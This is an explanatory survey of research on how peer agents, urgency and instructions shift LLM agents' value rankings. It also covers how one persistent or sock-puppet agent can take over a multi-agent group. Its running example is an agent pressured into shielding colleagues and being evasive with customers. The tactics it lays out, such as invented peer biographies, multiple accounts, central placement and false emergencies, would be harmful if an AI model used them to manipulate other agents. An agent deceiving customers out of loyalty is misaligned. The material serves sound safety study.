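Estimating a ranking also takes many observations. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats each question as a contest between two values and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every value a strength. In the model's standard form, if honesty has strength a and loyalty has strength b, honesty wins a contest with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). If honesty leads by 0.4, it wins about 60% of the time and loyalty wins the other 40%, so one evasive reply is weak evidence about the ranking. The post adds a term for questions whose wording favours one of the values, because otherwise a slanted set of questions would look like a preference.

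*Stick to your Role!* (2024), a study of 21 models, distinguishes two terms from psychology, ipsative stability and rank-order stability. Ipsative stability, the relevant one here, concerns the order of values within one individual. Rank-order stability, despite its name, concerns whether individuals keep their places relative to one another, such as whether the most honest person in a group remains the most honest. A manager who raised the weight of loyalty equally in every agent could move loyalty above honesty in all of them without changing which agent is the most loyal.

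### Scores for 56 values

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how pressure from other agents changes value scores in *ValueFlow*. They generated ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, which psychologists use to compare values across countries. One question asks whether everyone should have the same opportunities in society. For each value, a yes supports the value in seven questions and rejects it in three. A language model graded each answer from 0 for a firm no to 10 for a firm yes, and the value's score was the average of the ten grades after reversing those for the three negative questions. Human annotators checked 168 of the questions and agreed with the intended direction of 87% of them, so some questions may be measuring the wrong thing.

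The agent under test reads answers from five other agents before it gives its own. Liu and colleagues pushed some of those five to an extreme by telling them, for instance, that they strongly valued equality or very much disliked it. They then varied the pressure and compared the tested agent's score, y, with the average score of the five, x̄. The results lay roughly on a straight line:

y = βx̄ + c

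The slope β measures how sensitive an agent is to its peers. If β is 0.5 and the peers' average falls by 4 points, the agent's score falls by 2. Averaged over all 56 values, β was 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.56 for Qwen3 8B and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B.

The slope β corresponds to the susceptibility λ in the averaging model. If the agent weights all five peers equally, each peer supplies between 6% and 12% of the agent's new score. Because the peers had no names, titles or histories, β measures how open an agent is to the group as a whole and cannot show whether it would give more weight to its manager.

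The slope β varied more between values than between models. For Qwen3 8B, it was 1.05 for preserving one's public image, 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns and 0.89 for curiosity, while values such as true friendship and self-discipline had some of the lowest slopes. Values concerned with other people's welfare averaged 0.45, and the three other broad groups in Schwartz's theory averaged between 0.61 and 0.62. Liu and colleagues conclude that peers have less influence on widely shared, prosocial values.

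That explanation doesn't fit all the data. The two items about pleasure and enjoying life averaged 0.42, the same as the items about equality, peace and the environment, and social power was among the most resistant values. A simpler possibility is that models resist pressure on any question where training has given them a firm answer, whether that friendship is good or that controlling people is bad.

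The differences between individual values are also less certain than the differences between groups. When the researchers estimated the 56 slopes again with five new questions per value, the new ranking of the slopes had a correlation of 0.60 with the old one. Someone using these slopes to decide which values to monitor would get the broad pattern right but many of the details wrong.

Two further experiments show what the slope, β, depends on. Telling the tested agent to give high weight to others' views generally raised β, though the increase varied widely between values. Varying the peers' backgrounds also raised it. Qwen3 8B moved further when the five peers answered as people from different countries and fields than when they shared a background, even though the peers' average score was about the same. Moving further is reasonable if diverse peers reached their views independently, but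 here the same instruction had pushed them all to the same extreme, and an attacker could do the same with five invented biographies.

The researchers also checked whether the agents were responding to confidence rather than to values. They told the peers to have very strong opinions, without mentioning any value. Across ten values, the tested agent's score then varied over a range of 1.94 points, compared with 6.12 when the peers promoted or attacked the value itself. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining 68% of the effect to the content of the peers' answers. This split is approximate because the confident peers still expressed views on the value when they answered questions about it. In earlier experiments on factual questions, answers shown without a speaker accounted for most of the conformity, but the researchers did not test the peers' answers this way.

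### How the same pressure can reverse two values

If an agent's slopes for two values differ, the values can change places even when peers lower both by the same amount. The simple averaging model rules this out because it treats the agent as equally open to influence on every value, which leaves the margin between the two unchanged. With different slopes, the margin changes by the difference between the slopes times the change in the peers' average.

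Qwen3 8B's average slope was 0.473 for the values Schwartz groups under benevolence, such as helpfulness, and 0.632 for those under achievement, such as success. Suppose an agent has these slopes for helpfulness and success, with invented starting scores, and its peers become equally dismissive of both.

| Fall in the peers' average on both values | Helpfulness | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.60 | 8.00 |
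| 2 | 6.65 | 6.74 |
| 4 | 5.71 | 5.47 |

Helpfulness overtakes success when the peers' average has fallen by 0.40/(0.632 − 0.473), or about 2.5 points, even though no peer has said that helpfulness matters more. If the slopes were the same for upward pressure, equal enthusiasm for both values could move success above helpfulness. An agent that scored helpfulness at 6.0 and success at 5.6 would end at 7.9 and 8.1 after its peers' average rose by 4 on both. A manager who praised every value on the company's website equally could then change their order, and a filter for messages that rank one value above another would not detect it.

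The furniture maker's three values may have unequal slopes too. For GPT-4o, the peers' average explained 5% of the variation in its honesty score, 77% in its loyalty score and 86% in its wealth score. These percentages measure how closely the scores follow a line, not how steep it is, but Liu and colleagues found that poor fits mostly occur where the slope is close to zero. GPT-4o's honesty score therefore probably moved little while its loyalty and wealth scores followed the peers. Qwen3 8B showed no such contrast, with 62% for honesty and 44% for loyalty.

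Even so, an agent can score higher on one value than another without giving it higher priority. Each value has its own ten questions, and none of them makes the agent give up one value for another. An agent could score 8.1 for success and 7.9 for helpfulness because the questions about success were easier to agree with, then choose helpfulness whenever the two conflicted. The calculation shows that unequal slopes can reverse the order of two scores. To show that they also reverse the agent's priorities, researchers would need to have the same peers speak before the agent faced a series of conflicts between values.

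### How far a push travels

If each agent's answers feed into the next agent's context, the slope also determines how far a change spreads. Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers of five, pushed only the first layer, and tracked three values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. By the linear formula, 94%, 21% and 2% of a push should remain after three more layers. The results followed this pattern. The shift in the first value persisted, while the last value quickly moved back towards normal.

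The effect of a push also depended on the network's layout. The researchers pushed a single agent in chains, trees, stars and other networks, and measured the change in the final agents' scores as a fraction of the change in the pushed agent's score. A push had more effect when it began at a central agent or one whose answers could reach more of the final agents. It had less effect when the pushed agent also read answers from many unpushed agents, whose answers diluted the push. The average effect was largest in the mesh network, at 0.21. That is well short of a takeover, in which one source determines more than half of a group's final position.

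Averages can hide a large shift in one agent. In a further set of 60 cases, the final agent that moved most moved 2.4 times as far as the average final agent, and in 15 cases it moved by more than 0.3 of the push. If that agent writes to customers, the average understates the shift that affects them. A designer also can't easily predict the result from the diagram. A formula combining the slope, the reach of the pushed agent and its number of incoming links explained only 12% of the variation in the observed effects.

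The last network experiment gave the agents an ordinary writing task instead of questions about values. A planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter turned the outline into about 250 words, and a reviser polished the draft. The topics were remote work, AI assistants in education and what makes a meaningful career. When the researchers told only the planner to value detachment or national security, the final pieces scored between 6.89 and 7 for that value on a 1-to-7 scale. Without the instruction, they scored 3 or 4.

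Liu and colleagues describe this as nearly lossless transmission of a value. A competent drafter and reviser should produce the same result anyway, because the planner's outline set the stance and the reviser was told not to add new claims. The drafter may have written up someone else's argument without adopting any of it. This makes no difference to someone reading the finished piece, but the experiment can't show whether the drafter's own ordering of values changed, because nobody asked the drafter about anything else.

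### Sudden changes and their direction

The straight lines in *ValueFlow* suggest that influence grows steadily with pressure. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found a pattern that looks quite different in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*. They told a model that it had previously answered yes or no to a question and that some percentage of its ten peers had disagreed, then asked for its final answer. The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI.

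The chance that a model would change its answer followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low while few peers disagreed, rose steeply over a narrow range and then levelled off. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually changed its answer only when a large majority of peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, tested on the economic questions about green energy, changed its answer when 40% to 50% of peers disagreed.

The two shapes are compatible. Suppose a model's leaning towards yes falls steadily as more peers say no, and it answers yes whenever the leaning is above zero. Its answer will stay the same for a long time and then change abruptly. A little randomness turns that jump into an S-shaped curve. A graded score averaged over ten questions can show the steady fall, while a single yes-or-no answer shows only whether the leaning has crossed zero. An agent that gives the same answer under 60% disagreement as under none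 may therefore be much closer to changing it than it was with no disagreement.

The direction of the pressure also mattered. The researchers worded their questions to ask about values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions or intentions. The table shows the percentage of peers who had to disagree before Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer on green energy half the time, rounded to the nearest whole number.

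| What the question asked about | From yes to no | From no to yes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |

Peers found it harder to talk the model out of a value than into one, and for attitudes the pattern reversed. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert relate this to human biases, such as giving negative information more weight. A simpler explanation is that the researchers assigned the model's "previous" answer, which may not have been the one it would have given. Without pressure, a model would probably say that it values green energy's benefits for society, so an assigned "no" is easy to change. It might well deny that its feelings about green energy are positive because of the financial benefits, so an assigned "yes" to that question would also be easy to change. On this reading, the asymmetry reflects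 which answers the model already favored and is little evidence of a difference between values and attitudes.

Whatever its cause, the asymmetry can determine what a group does. The researchers put 100 simulated agents in networks and asked them the question about feelings and financial benefits. Agents changed a yes to a no at 55% disagreement, but changed a no to a yes only at 95%. When 80% of the agents started with no, all the agents soon agreed on no in every network. When 80% started with yes and every agent could see all the others, the group never agreed. The thresholds explain both results, because an opposing majority of 80% is enough to change a yes but not a no.

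The slopes in *ValueFlow* also cover pressure in only one direction for each value. Liu and colleagues pushed a value down if the agent initially scored it 6 or more, and up if it scored lower. The slope for a value that started high therefore describes how the agent responds to attacks on that value, and its response to praise may differ.

Google and OpenAI released Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and the newest models in *ValueFlow* date from 2025. The thresholds of two models from the same generation differed so much that neither model is a good guide to one from late 2026.

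### Shared reasons in moral debates

In longer exchanges, researchers can look at the reasons models give as well as their answers. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 contested dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model in a pair chose one of five verdicts on who was to blame and explained its choice. If the two disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

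GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1% of the dilemmas when debating Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 0.6% when debating Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41% of them. These rates understate the contrast, because they include dilemmas on which the models agreed at once. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them and GPT-4.1 in six.

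However, Gemini was not simply giving in. The two models went from disagreeing to agreeing in only 290 debates, so at least 122 of Gemini's revisions ended without agreement. Some revisions may also reflect instability in Gemini's answers, since models often change their answers when they reconsider alone.

To study values, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured similarity by dividing the number of values two explanations shared by the number that appeared in either. Similarity rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, and by 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty, and GPT-4.1 most often took up empathy.

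This is evidence that models which come to agree on a verdict also give similar reasons, but it doesn't show that a change in values produced the agreement. A model that decides the writer did nothing wrong must then defend that verdict, and it can reuse the other model's explanation to do so. The labels are also rough. When a person and the labelling model labelled the same explanations, the similarity between their labels was 0.53, barely higher than the 0.4 to 0.5 between two debating models that agreed.

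One of the study's checks also suggests that the reasons models give can change more easily than their behaviour. When told to emphasise empathy and understanding, the models appealed to that value 20% to 40% more often, but the debates otherwise changed little.

The order of speaking had a large effect. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict before answering, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. GPT-4.1 almost never revised a verdict it had already given, but it was the quickest model to adopt another's verdict when it had not yet given its own. Deutsch and Gerard's students similarly made far fewer conforming errors after writing down their own answers. An agent may therefore resist a manager's message only because it has already committed itself to an answer, so the timing of the message may matter as much as its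 content.

### Rankings under instruction and urgency

Two studies from 2026 measure value rankings directly. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to change the rankings of eight models with six kinds of prompt, including direct instructions, personas, persuasion and scenarios. They conclude that the rankings are not stable. Scenarios were the most effective method, and larger models' rankings were much easier to change than smaller models'. They also found that some values, such as privacy and respect, are correlated, so pressure on one value may change the position of another that the prompt doesn't mention.

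The finding about size does not clearly apply to peer pressure. In *ValueFlow*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the least sensitive to its peers and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was the most sensitive. One possible reason is that larger models are better at following instructions, such as a prompt to reorder their values, but five peers who disagree with a model have not instructed it to do anything.

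*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) puts ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, into situations where two values conflict. In one, a country wants to build a dam that would give it control over the region but ruin its downstream neighbours' ecosystems. The study uses the ten broad values in Schwartz's theory, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 6 how far each response acts on a value.

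Instructions could easily reorder these values. The researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle, naming each of the ten values in turn. The named value came first in all 20 cases, although in two of them it already ranked first. Power rose to first from ninth place in GPT-5.2 and from last in Qwen3-Max. The measured ranking did reverse, but this shows little about how vulnerable the models are to pressure, because the prompt asked them to play a role. Novelists and debating coaches need an assistant that can do this.

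A second scale, from −2 to +2, recorded how favourably the responses spoke of each value. Even when prompts invited the ten models to affirm a value, the average score was −0.06 for power and −0.11 for conformity. When prompts invited criticism, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) stayed at or above zero in every model, while six other values fell below zero in all of them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues infer that a model can act on a value it does not endorse. That distinction is useful, but the second scale also measures text written in response to a prompt. A lukewarm essay on power may reflect how people usually write about power rather than a commitment that would survive pressure.

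The study's test of pressure is more relevant, but the pressure did not come from people. The models were told that delay would cause the whole system to fail, that they could not compromise and that they had to choose immediately. Security gained priority in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, and achievement gained in nine. Hedonism fell in all ten, and tradition fell by 0.54 on average. Security therefore gained an average of 1.12 points on tradition. A change of that size would reverse their order in a model that had ranked tradition slightly higher.

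A source with no authority could exploit the effect of urgency by claiming an emergency. A manager's message often combines authority with urgency, so researchers who compared it with a relaxed note from a stranger would attribute some of the deadline's effect to the manager's position. The ban on compromise may also explain part of the shift, since a model that must sacrifice one value cannot give the balanced answer it otherwise would.

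Scores on Schwartz's ten broad values don't show the conflict in the furniture maker's example. His theory places both honesty and loyalty under benevolence, so an agent could reverse their priority while its benevolence score stayed the same. To detect the reversal, a test would need scenarios written to set honesty against loyalty.

None of these studies changes who endorses a value while keeping the message the same, then measures how the model ranks its values. Liu and colleagues and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use anonymous peers. In the moral debates, a different partner also brings different arguments. Tang and colleagues compare kinds of prompt, and in the value-conflict study the model plays the people involved rather than weighing their views. Experiments that attribute a view to an expert, a friend or a fellow group member do vary the source, but they measure answers rather than value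 rankings. Together, the two lines of work make it plausible that a trusted source could reverse a ranking that a stranger could not, especially when the model only slightly favors one value over another, but how much more influence the trusted source would have is unknown.

### Action, and what remains afterwards

A reversed ranking matters mainly if it affects what an agent does. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared three ways of extracting values from models' answers to survey questions and found that the resulting values correlated only weakly with the models' preferences between actions. The study predates the current generation of models, but the problem is general. Whether an agent says it puts honesty or loyalty first may not predict whether it tells the customer about the forgotten order.

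Because an agent's stated values correlate only weakly with its behavior, a safety test that asked it to rank its values after a conversation with its manager could raise a false alarm. It could also miss an agent that had learned to cover for colleagues while still giving the approved ranking. It would be safer to test the agent on the task itself, with forgotten orders, billing errors and missed deadlines, and count how often it acts honestly.

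There is even less evidence on how long a change lasts. *ValueFlow* and the studies of yes-or-no questions, moral debates and value conflicts all measure a model's answers while the pressure is still in its context. The closest result on persistence is Tang and colleagues' finding that scenarios can help entrench a ranking.

Two studies give reason to expect a model to return to its earlier ranking once a message is gone. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models adapt somewhat to different personas but rarely give fundamentally different value judgements. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that their answers varied around a stable centre. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less varied values than any national group in the World Values Survey. Such a centre would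 act as an anchor in the averaging model.

The second study goes further and argues that the centre resists correction. Part of its case comes from a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict emojis and often repeated the same wrong answer. Repeated mistakes about emojis are weak evidence that a value such as honesty would resist correction. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 20 cases in which an instruction put the named value first. Both could be true if a model's values are stable by default but easy to override on request. Any change would then last only as long as the request stays in the context.

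An agent's own replies could make a shift under pressure last longer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that giving a verdict in one round multiplied the odds of giving it again in the next by 8.3 for GPT-4.1, 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. Part of this effect may reflect a settled opinion about the particular dilemma, since their formula accounts for each model's general preference among verdicts but not its view of each case. If the rest comes from the earlier reply itself, one evasive message to a customer could make the next one more likely, even after the manager has stopped writing.

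Training can make a change permanent by altering the model's parameters. *Survey-to-Behavior* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers to survey questions about values and tests them in new situations. A company could accidentally make a change permanent by training its agent on past correspondence, if the manager's influence had shaped many of the letters.

For an agent with fixed parameters, a test of whether a change in priorities persists has to remove the pressure in stages. Deleting the manager's message would show whether the change depends on the agent seeing that message. Deleting the agent's evasive replies as well would show whether it was copying its own earlier answers. If it still shielded colleagues after that, the cause would have to be something else it had stored, such as a note in its memory that loyalty comes first at this firm. Removing the note should then restore the original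 ranking of values.

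## How one persistent agent can take over a group

Suppose the furniture maker runs six agents, which handle mail, purchasing, deliveries and other work, and which discuss awkward cases before one of them answers the customer. Five put honesty first. The sixth has instructions to put loyalty first and never changes its position. Each of the five reads the sixth agent's messages, along with messages from four colleagues who have also been reading them, so the sixth agent influences each of the five both directly and through the other four.

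### Why an agent that never moves prevails

If the five have no anchors, they all end up at the sixth agent's position, as in the earlier averaging example. Each agent's new position is an average of positions already in the group, so its new distance from the sixth agent is an average of the old distances. The sixth agent's distance from itself is always zero, which lowers every average that includes it. Nothing in the model raises the distances again, so they shrink towards zero.

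If the five favour honesty by 0.2 and the sixth favours loyalty by 0.8, they start 1 apart. With an inertia of 0.5 and equal attention to the other five members, each of the five closes 10% of the remaining distance to the sixth per round. Their margin for honesty falls to +0.10, then +0.01, then −0.07, so loyalty overtakes honesty in the third round. If the five gave the sixth only 5% of their attention, loyalty would still overtake honesty, but in the ninth round.

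The sixth agent can take over the group even if only the purchasing agent reads its messages, because the purchasing agent moves first and the others follow. The sixth agent also doesn't need to be competent or respected, as Abedini and colleagues point out, because it wins by refusing to move. A second agent that never moved from honesty would prevent a complete takeover, since the rest would settle between the two. But if the rest gave equal attention to both, their margin would be −0.3, which still puts loyalty first.

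### The takeover condition

Anchors limit this process. With an anchor, only a share ψ of an agent's settled position, its long-run susceptibility, comes from what it reads. Let w be the attention each ordinary agent gives the persistent one, and q the share of each ordinary agent's final position that comes from it. An ordinary agent takes in the persistent agent's position directly, with weight w, and indirectly through colleagues who have already absorbed a share q of it:

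q = ψ[w + (1−w)q], which gives q = ψw/[1 − ψ(1−w)]

With ψ at 0.8 and w at 0.2, the persistent agent's direct influence is only 0.16, but q is 0.44. Its colleagues nearly triple its influence by passing it on. In the example, an agent reading five fixed messages would still favour honesty by 0.04, but an agent reading messages from five colleagues, four of whom are open to persuasion, ends up favouring loyalty by 0.24.

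In a fully connected group of N agents, where everyone reads everyone else, Abedini and colleagues prove that the persistent agent takes over, determining more than half of the average final position, when

w > ((N−2)/N)·((1−ψ)/ψ)

For six agents and a ψ of 0.8, the threshold is about 0.17. An equal share of attention is 0.2, which is above the threshold, so the persistent agent needs no special standing to determine about 54% of the outcome. That figure counts the persistent agent's own position, which it determines entirely. Each of the other five agents takes 44% of its final position from the persistent agent and 56% from the combined anchors of all five ordinary agents.

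A takeover and a reversal of values are different events. The five agents reverse honesty and loyalty once q, the persistent agent's share of the outcome, exceeds 0.2, which happens when they give that agent a little over 6% of their attention. If they had started with a margin of 0.8 for honesty and the persistent agent had favoured loyalty by 0.2, that agent could have determined 54% of the outcome while honesty stayed well ahead.

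The layout of the group matters as much as attention. In a star network, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and the others communicate only with it. The table shows the results of Abedini and colleagues' formulas for six agents with a ψ of 0.8.

| Persistent agent's place | Attention needed for a takeover | Share of outcome with equal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | No minimum | 83% |
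| Fully connected group | 0.17 | 54% |
| Edge of a star | 0.35 | 40% |

When the persistent agent is at the centre of the group, the others receive messages only from it. It takes over whenever ψ exceeds 0.4 in a group of six, or 0.5 in a very large group.

Adding ordinary agents to a fully connected group reduces a persistent agent's influence, but only if they divide their attention equally. The persistent agent's share of the outcome falls to 49% when a seventh agent joins, and to 22% in a group of twenty. But if the persistent agent is a manager's assistant that always receives 30% of everyone's attention, it dominates a group of any size. An agent's standing therefore matters most in large groups, where an unknown agent would have little influence.

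A diagram of who writes to whom is not enough to determine w. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the averaging model because language-model agents do not combine everything they see, so exposure to a source differs from the source's influence. A designer who sets up equal channels among six agents may have created very unequal shares of influence.

### Tests on groups of language models

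To test these predictions, Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four to eight agents on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B. The agents answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, which asked which software tool suits a request. Each agent answered alone, then took part in ten rounds of discussion, reporting each time how likely it thought each option was. The researchers gave one agent in each group a random wrong answer as its belief and told it to keep defending that answer.

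The researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen formula to the probabilities the agents reported, and R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, although the agents did not calculate averages themselves. A formula with adjustable numbers can match a discussion after the fact without explaining much about it, so the researchers also fitted the formula to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three. R² then ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. This test was still fairly easy, because discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also have scored well.

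The experiments with an attacker are more informative. The researchers took questions that the honest agents answered correctly when no attacker was present, and measured how often an agent that began with the right answer had a wrong one after ten rounds with an attacker. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected group, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. The theory predicts this order, but its figures aren't comparable with these percentages because they are shares of a position, not rates of changed answers. Larger groups generally resisted better, though less so when the attacker was at the centre.

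The 65% comes from tests in which the agents around a central attacker heard from no one else for ten rounds, and they still kept about a third of their correct answers. Many companies do use this layout, though, with one coordinating agent that hands out work and collects the results. Success rates also varied widely by model. In one set of tests with a highly persuasive attacker, the average was 49% against Ministral 3 14B and 9% against GPT-OSS-120B.

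Both tasks had correct answers, so applying the results to values is an inference. An agent that knows the right tool for a request can check the attacker's claim against that knowledge. It has no comparable way to check a claim that loyalty comes before honesty, which could make a takeover easier. But training may have made models more firmly committed to honesty than to a choice of tool. Liu and colleagues' network experiments did measure values, and the average influence of one agent was well short of a takeover.

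### How influence can feed on itself

So far, the shares of attention have stayed fixed, but sociologists have also modelled groups in which past influence increases future influence. *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (Tian, Fontan and colleagues, 2025) defines a member's social power as the average contribution of that member's starting opinion to everyone's final opinions. In the example, the persistent agent's social power is 54%.

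The DeGroot–Friedkin model describes how this power changes as a group discusses one issue after another. *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (2017) explains that before each new issue, the weight members put on their own opinion becomes equal to the power they had over the previous issue, so members who had more influence on one issue listen less to others on the next.

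Suppose three agents each begin by giving their own opinion a third of the weight. The mail agent splits its remaining weight equally between the other two, who each give the mail agent three quarters of theirs. The mail agent's power rises from 43% on the first issue to 48% on the second and 52% on the third, and eventually settles at 60%. Its modest advantage becomes a takeover because it gives its own opinion more weight over time while the other two give theirs less, even though no agent changes how it divides the remaining weight between its colleagues.

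If the other two gave the mail agent all the attention they paid to colleagues, its power would approach 100%. Anchors prevent that extreme. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) reports that no member can gain complete control in the version of the model with stubborn members. One member can still hold a majority of the power, and Tian and colleagues derive a condition a group must meet for this to happen.

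Some evidence from people supports this mechanism. The undergraduates who discussed 15 dilemmas became less open to influence after their opinions had prevailed in earlier discussions. An AI agent might gain confidence in the same way, but only if it keeps some memory of earlier discussions, such as a transcript. That record might also lead its colleagues to defer to it. In Bito and colleagues' experiments, a record of meetings that had adopted one participant's proposals was enough to make most models follow that participant more often.

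In larger experiments on language models, influence also builds on itself, though more around options or ideas than around agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known study in which people chose songs by unknown bands. For each of 13 models, thousands of agents took turns choosing four of 48 new songs by title, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. Some worked alone. Others joined one of 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents, where they could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. In half of these worlds, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

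In those worlds, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents working alone did. With the songs in random order, this held for 12 models. Early leads, which owed much to chance, therefore determined much of what the next 690 agents recommended. In the original study of people, songs that listeners liked independently gradually recovered, and popularity moved closer to appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. The agents' worlds showed no consistent recovery. The comparison is loose because the people heard music and the agents read lyrics, and Hashemi and colleagues call for a matched experiment with people.

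Taste in songs has no correct answer, so this experiment is closer to a question of values than a test of general knowledge would be. More capable models also followed the crowd less. When the list was in order of popularity, GPT-5 moved about as far from its independent choices as people did from theirs, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. The experiment predates the newest models, which may be even more resistant. But an agent that posts its view first, and makes sure others can see it, may gain some of the influence it would get from persisting.

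In working teams, early attention also attracts more attention. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning and question answering. Agents were more likely to revise, dispute or build on a claim that others had already responded to. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of agents did up to 24 percentage points more of the work than they would have under an equal split. All the agents in a group ran on the same model with the same instructions, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain this. However, Venkatesh and Cui measured activity, which can be high even when an agent persuades no one, for example when its claim draws many objections. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) similarly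 reports that when agents choose their own partners, well-connected agents attract more connections.

### Groups that tip and stay tipped

In the averaging model, agents with anchors drift back when a persistent agent leaves. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found groups that did not drift back. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Some pairs were trivial, such as cats and dogs, but many set two values against each other, such as national surveillance and digital privacy. Groups typically had 50 agents. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the opinions all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

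Let m be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent would choose the first opinion followed the same S-shaped curve:

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The number β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, steeply in the middle and slowly at the ends. If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, the group has two stable states, and in one of them most agents hold the opinion they would not otherwise prefer.

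As an invented example, suppose the first opinion is "honesty comes before loyalty", β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent chooses honesty 69% of the time when it sees an even split, but only 8% of the time when it sees 90% support for loyalty. In a large group, most agents end up choosing honesty if fewer than about 72% start out supporting loyalty. Above that level, the group settles at about 94% support for loyalty and tends to stay there, even though every agent leans towards honesty when it sees an even split.

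One persistent agent among fifty would barely affect this group. According to the model, about 20 persistent agents would have to join to shift the group from honesty to loyalty, and it would stay loyal after they left. Under averaging without anchors, by contrast, one persistent agent always brings the whole group to its position eventually, and a larger group only takes longer.

In the experiments, evenly divided groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" joined, the group switched to that opinion and kept it after they left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. According to the formula, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range with two stable states for Gemma 3 27B,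 about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a share of persistent agents below 10% could tip some groups of 50 or more.

A single agent could still cause such a change by appearing to be many. De Marzo and colleagues note that each agent responds to the opinions it sees, regardless of who is actually in the group. Someone who controls one account at the furniture maker could open twenty more, or have one agent post under several names.

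The experiment probably overstates how easily a working group would tip. The agents didn't remember their own opinions, had no system prompt telling them what to value, and had to give an opinion without reasoning, so they had little to base it on except the list of other agents' choices. The repeated text may also have influenced them more than its source did, as in Hu and Qu's experiments with unattributed answers. An agent with written instructions to put honesty first would have a stronger leaning, and if that leaning is strong enough, the second stable state disappears.

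De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The group could be abandoning a good value or a bad one, or neither, as when it chooses between cats and dogs. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) say in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that their similar measure does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values.

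Their experiments also show that a group can abandon its members' preferences without an attacker. Pairs of agents scored points for choosing the same word from two options, and each agent remembered its last five encounters. With some words, the group strengthened a preference that individual agents already had. With others, it reversed their preference or developed one where they had none. Llama agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" converged on "gay" more often once the group had at least six members. In simulations of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" rose from 60% with three agents to 98% with a hundred. Adding agents can therefore weaken an attacker's influence while making some other shift more certain. To attribute a change to a persistent agent, an experimenter also has to test a group of the same size without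 one.

### Why a majority vote may not help

Voting can protect a group against one bad agent, but only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. If five agents each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the other four votes add nothing. A shared influence can do more harm than copying. If it raises each agent's chance of error to 60%, voting raises the group's chance of error further, to 68%, even if the remaining randomness in the agents' answers is independent.

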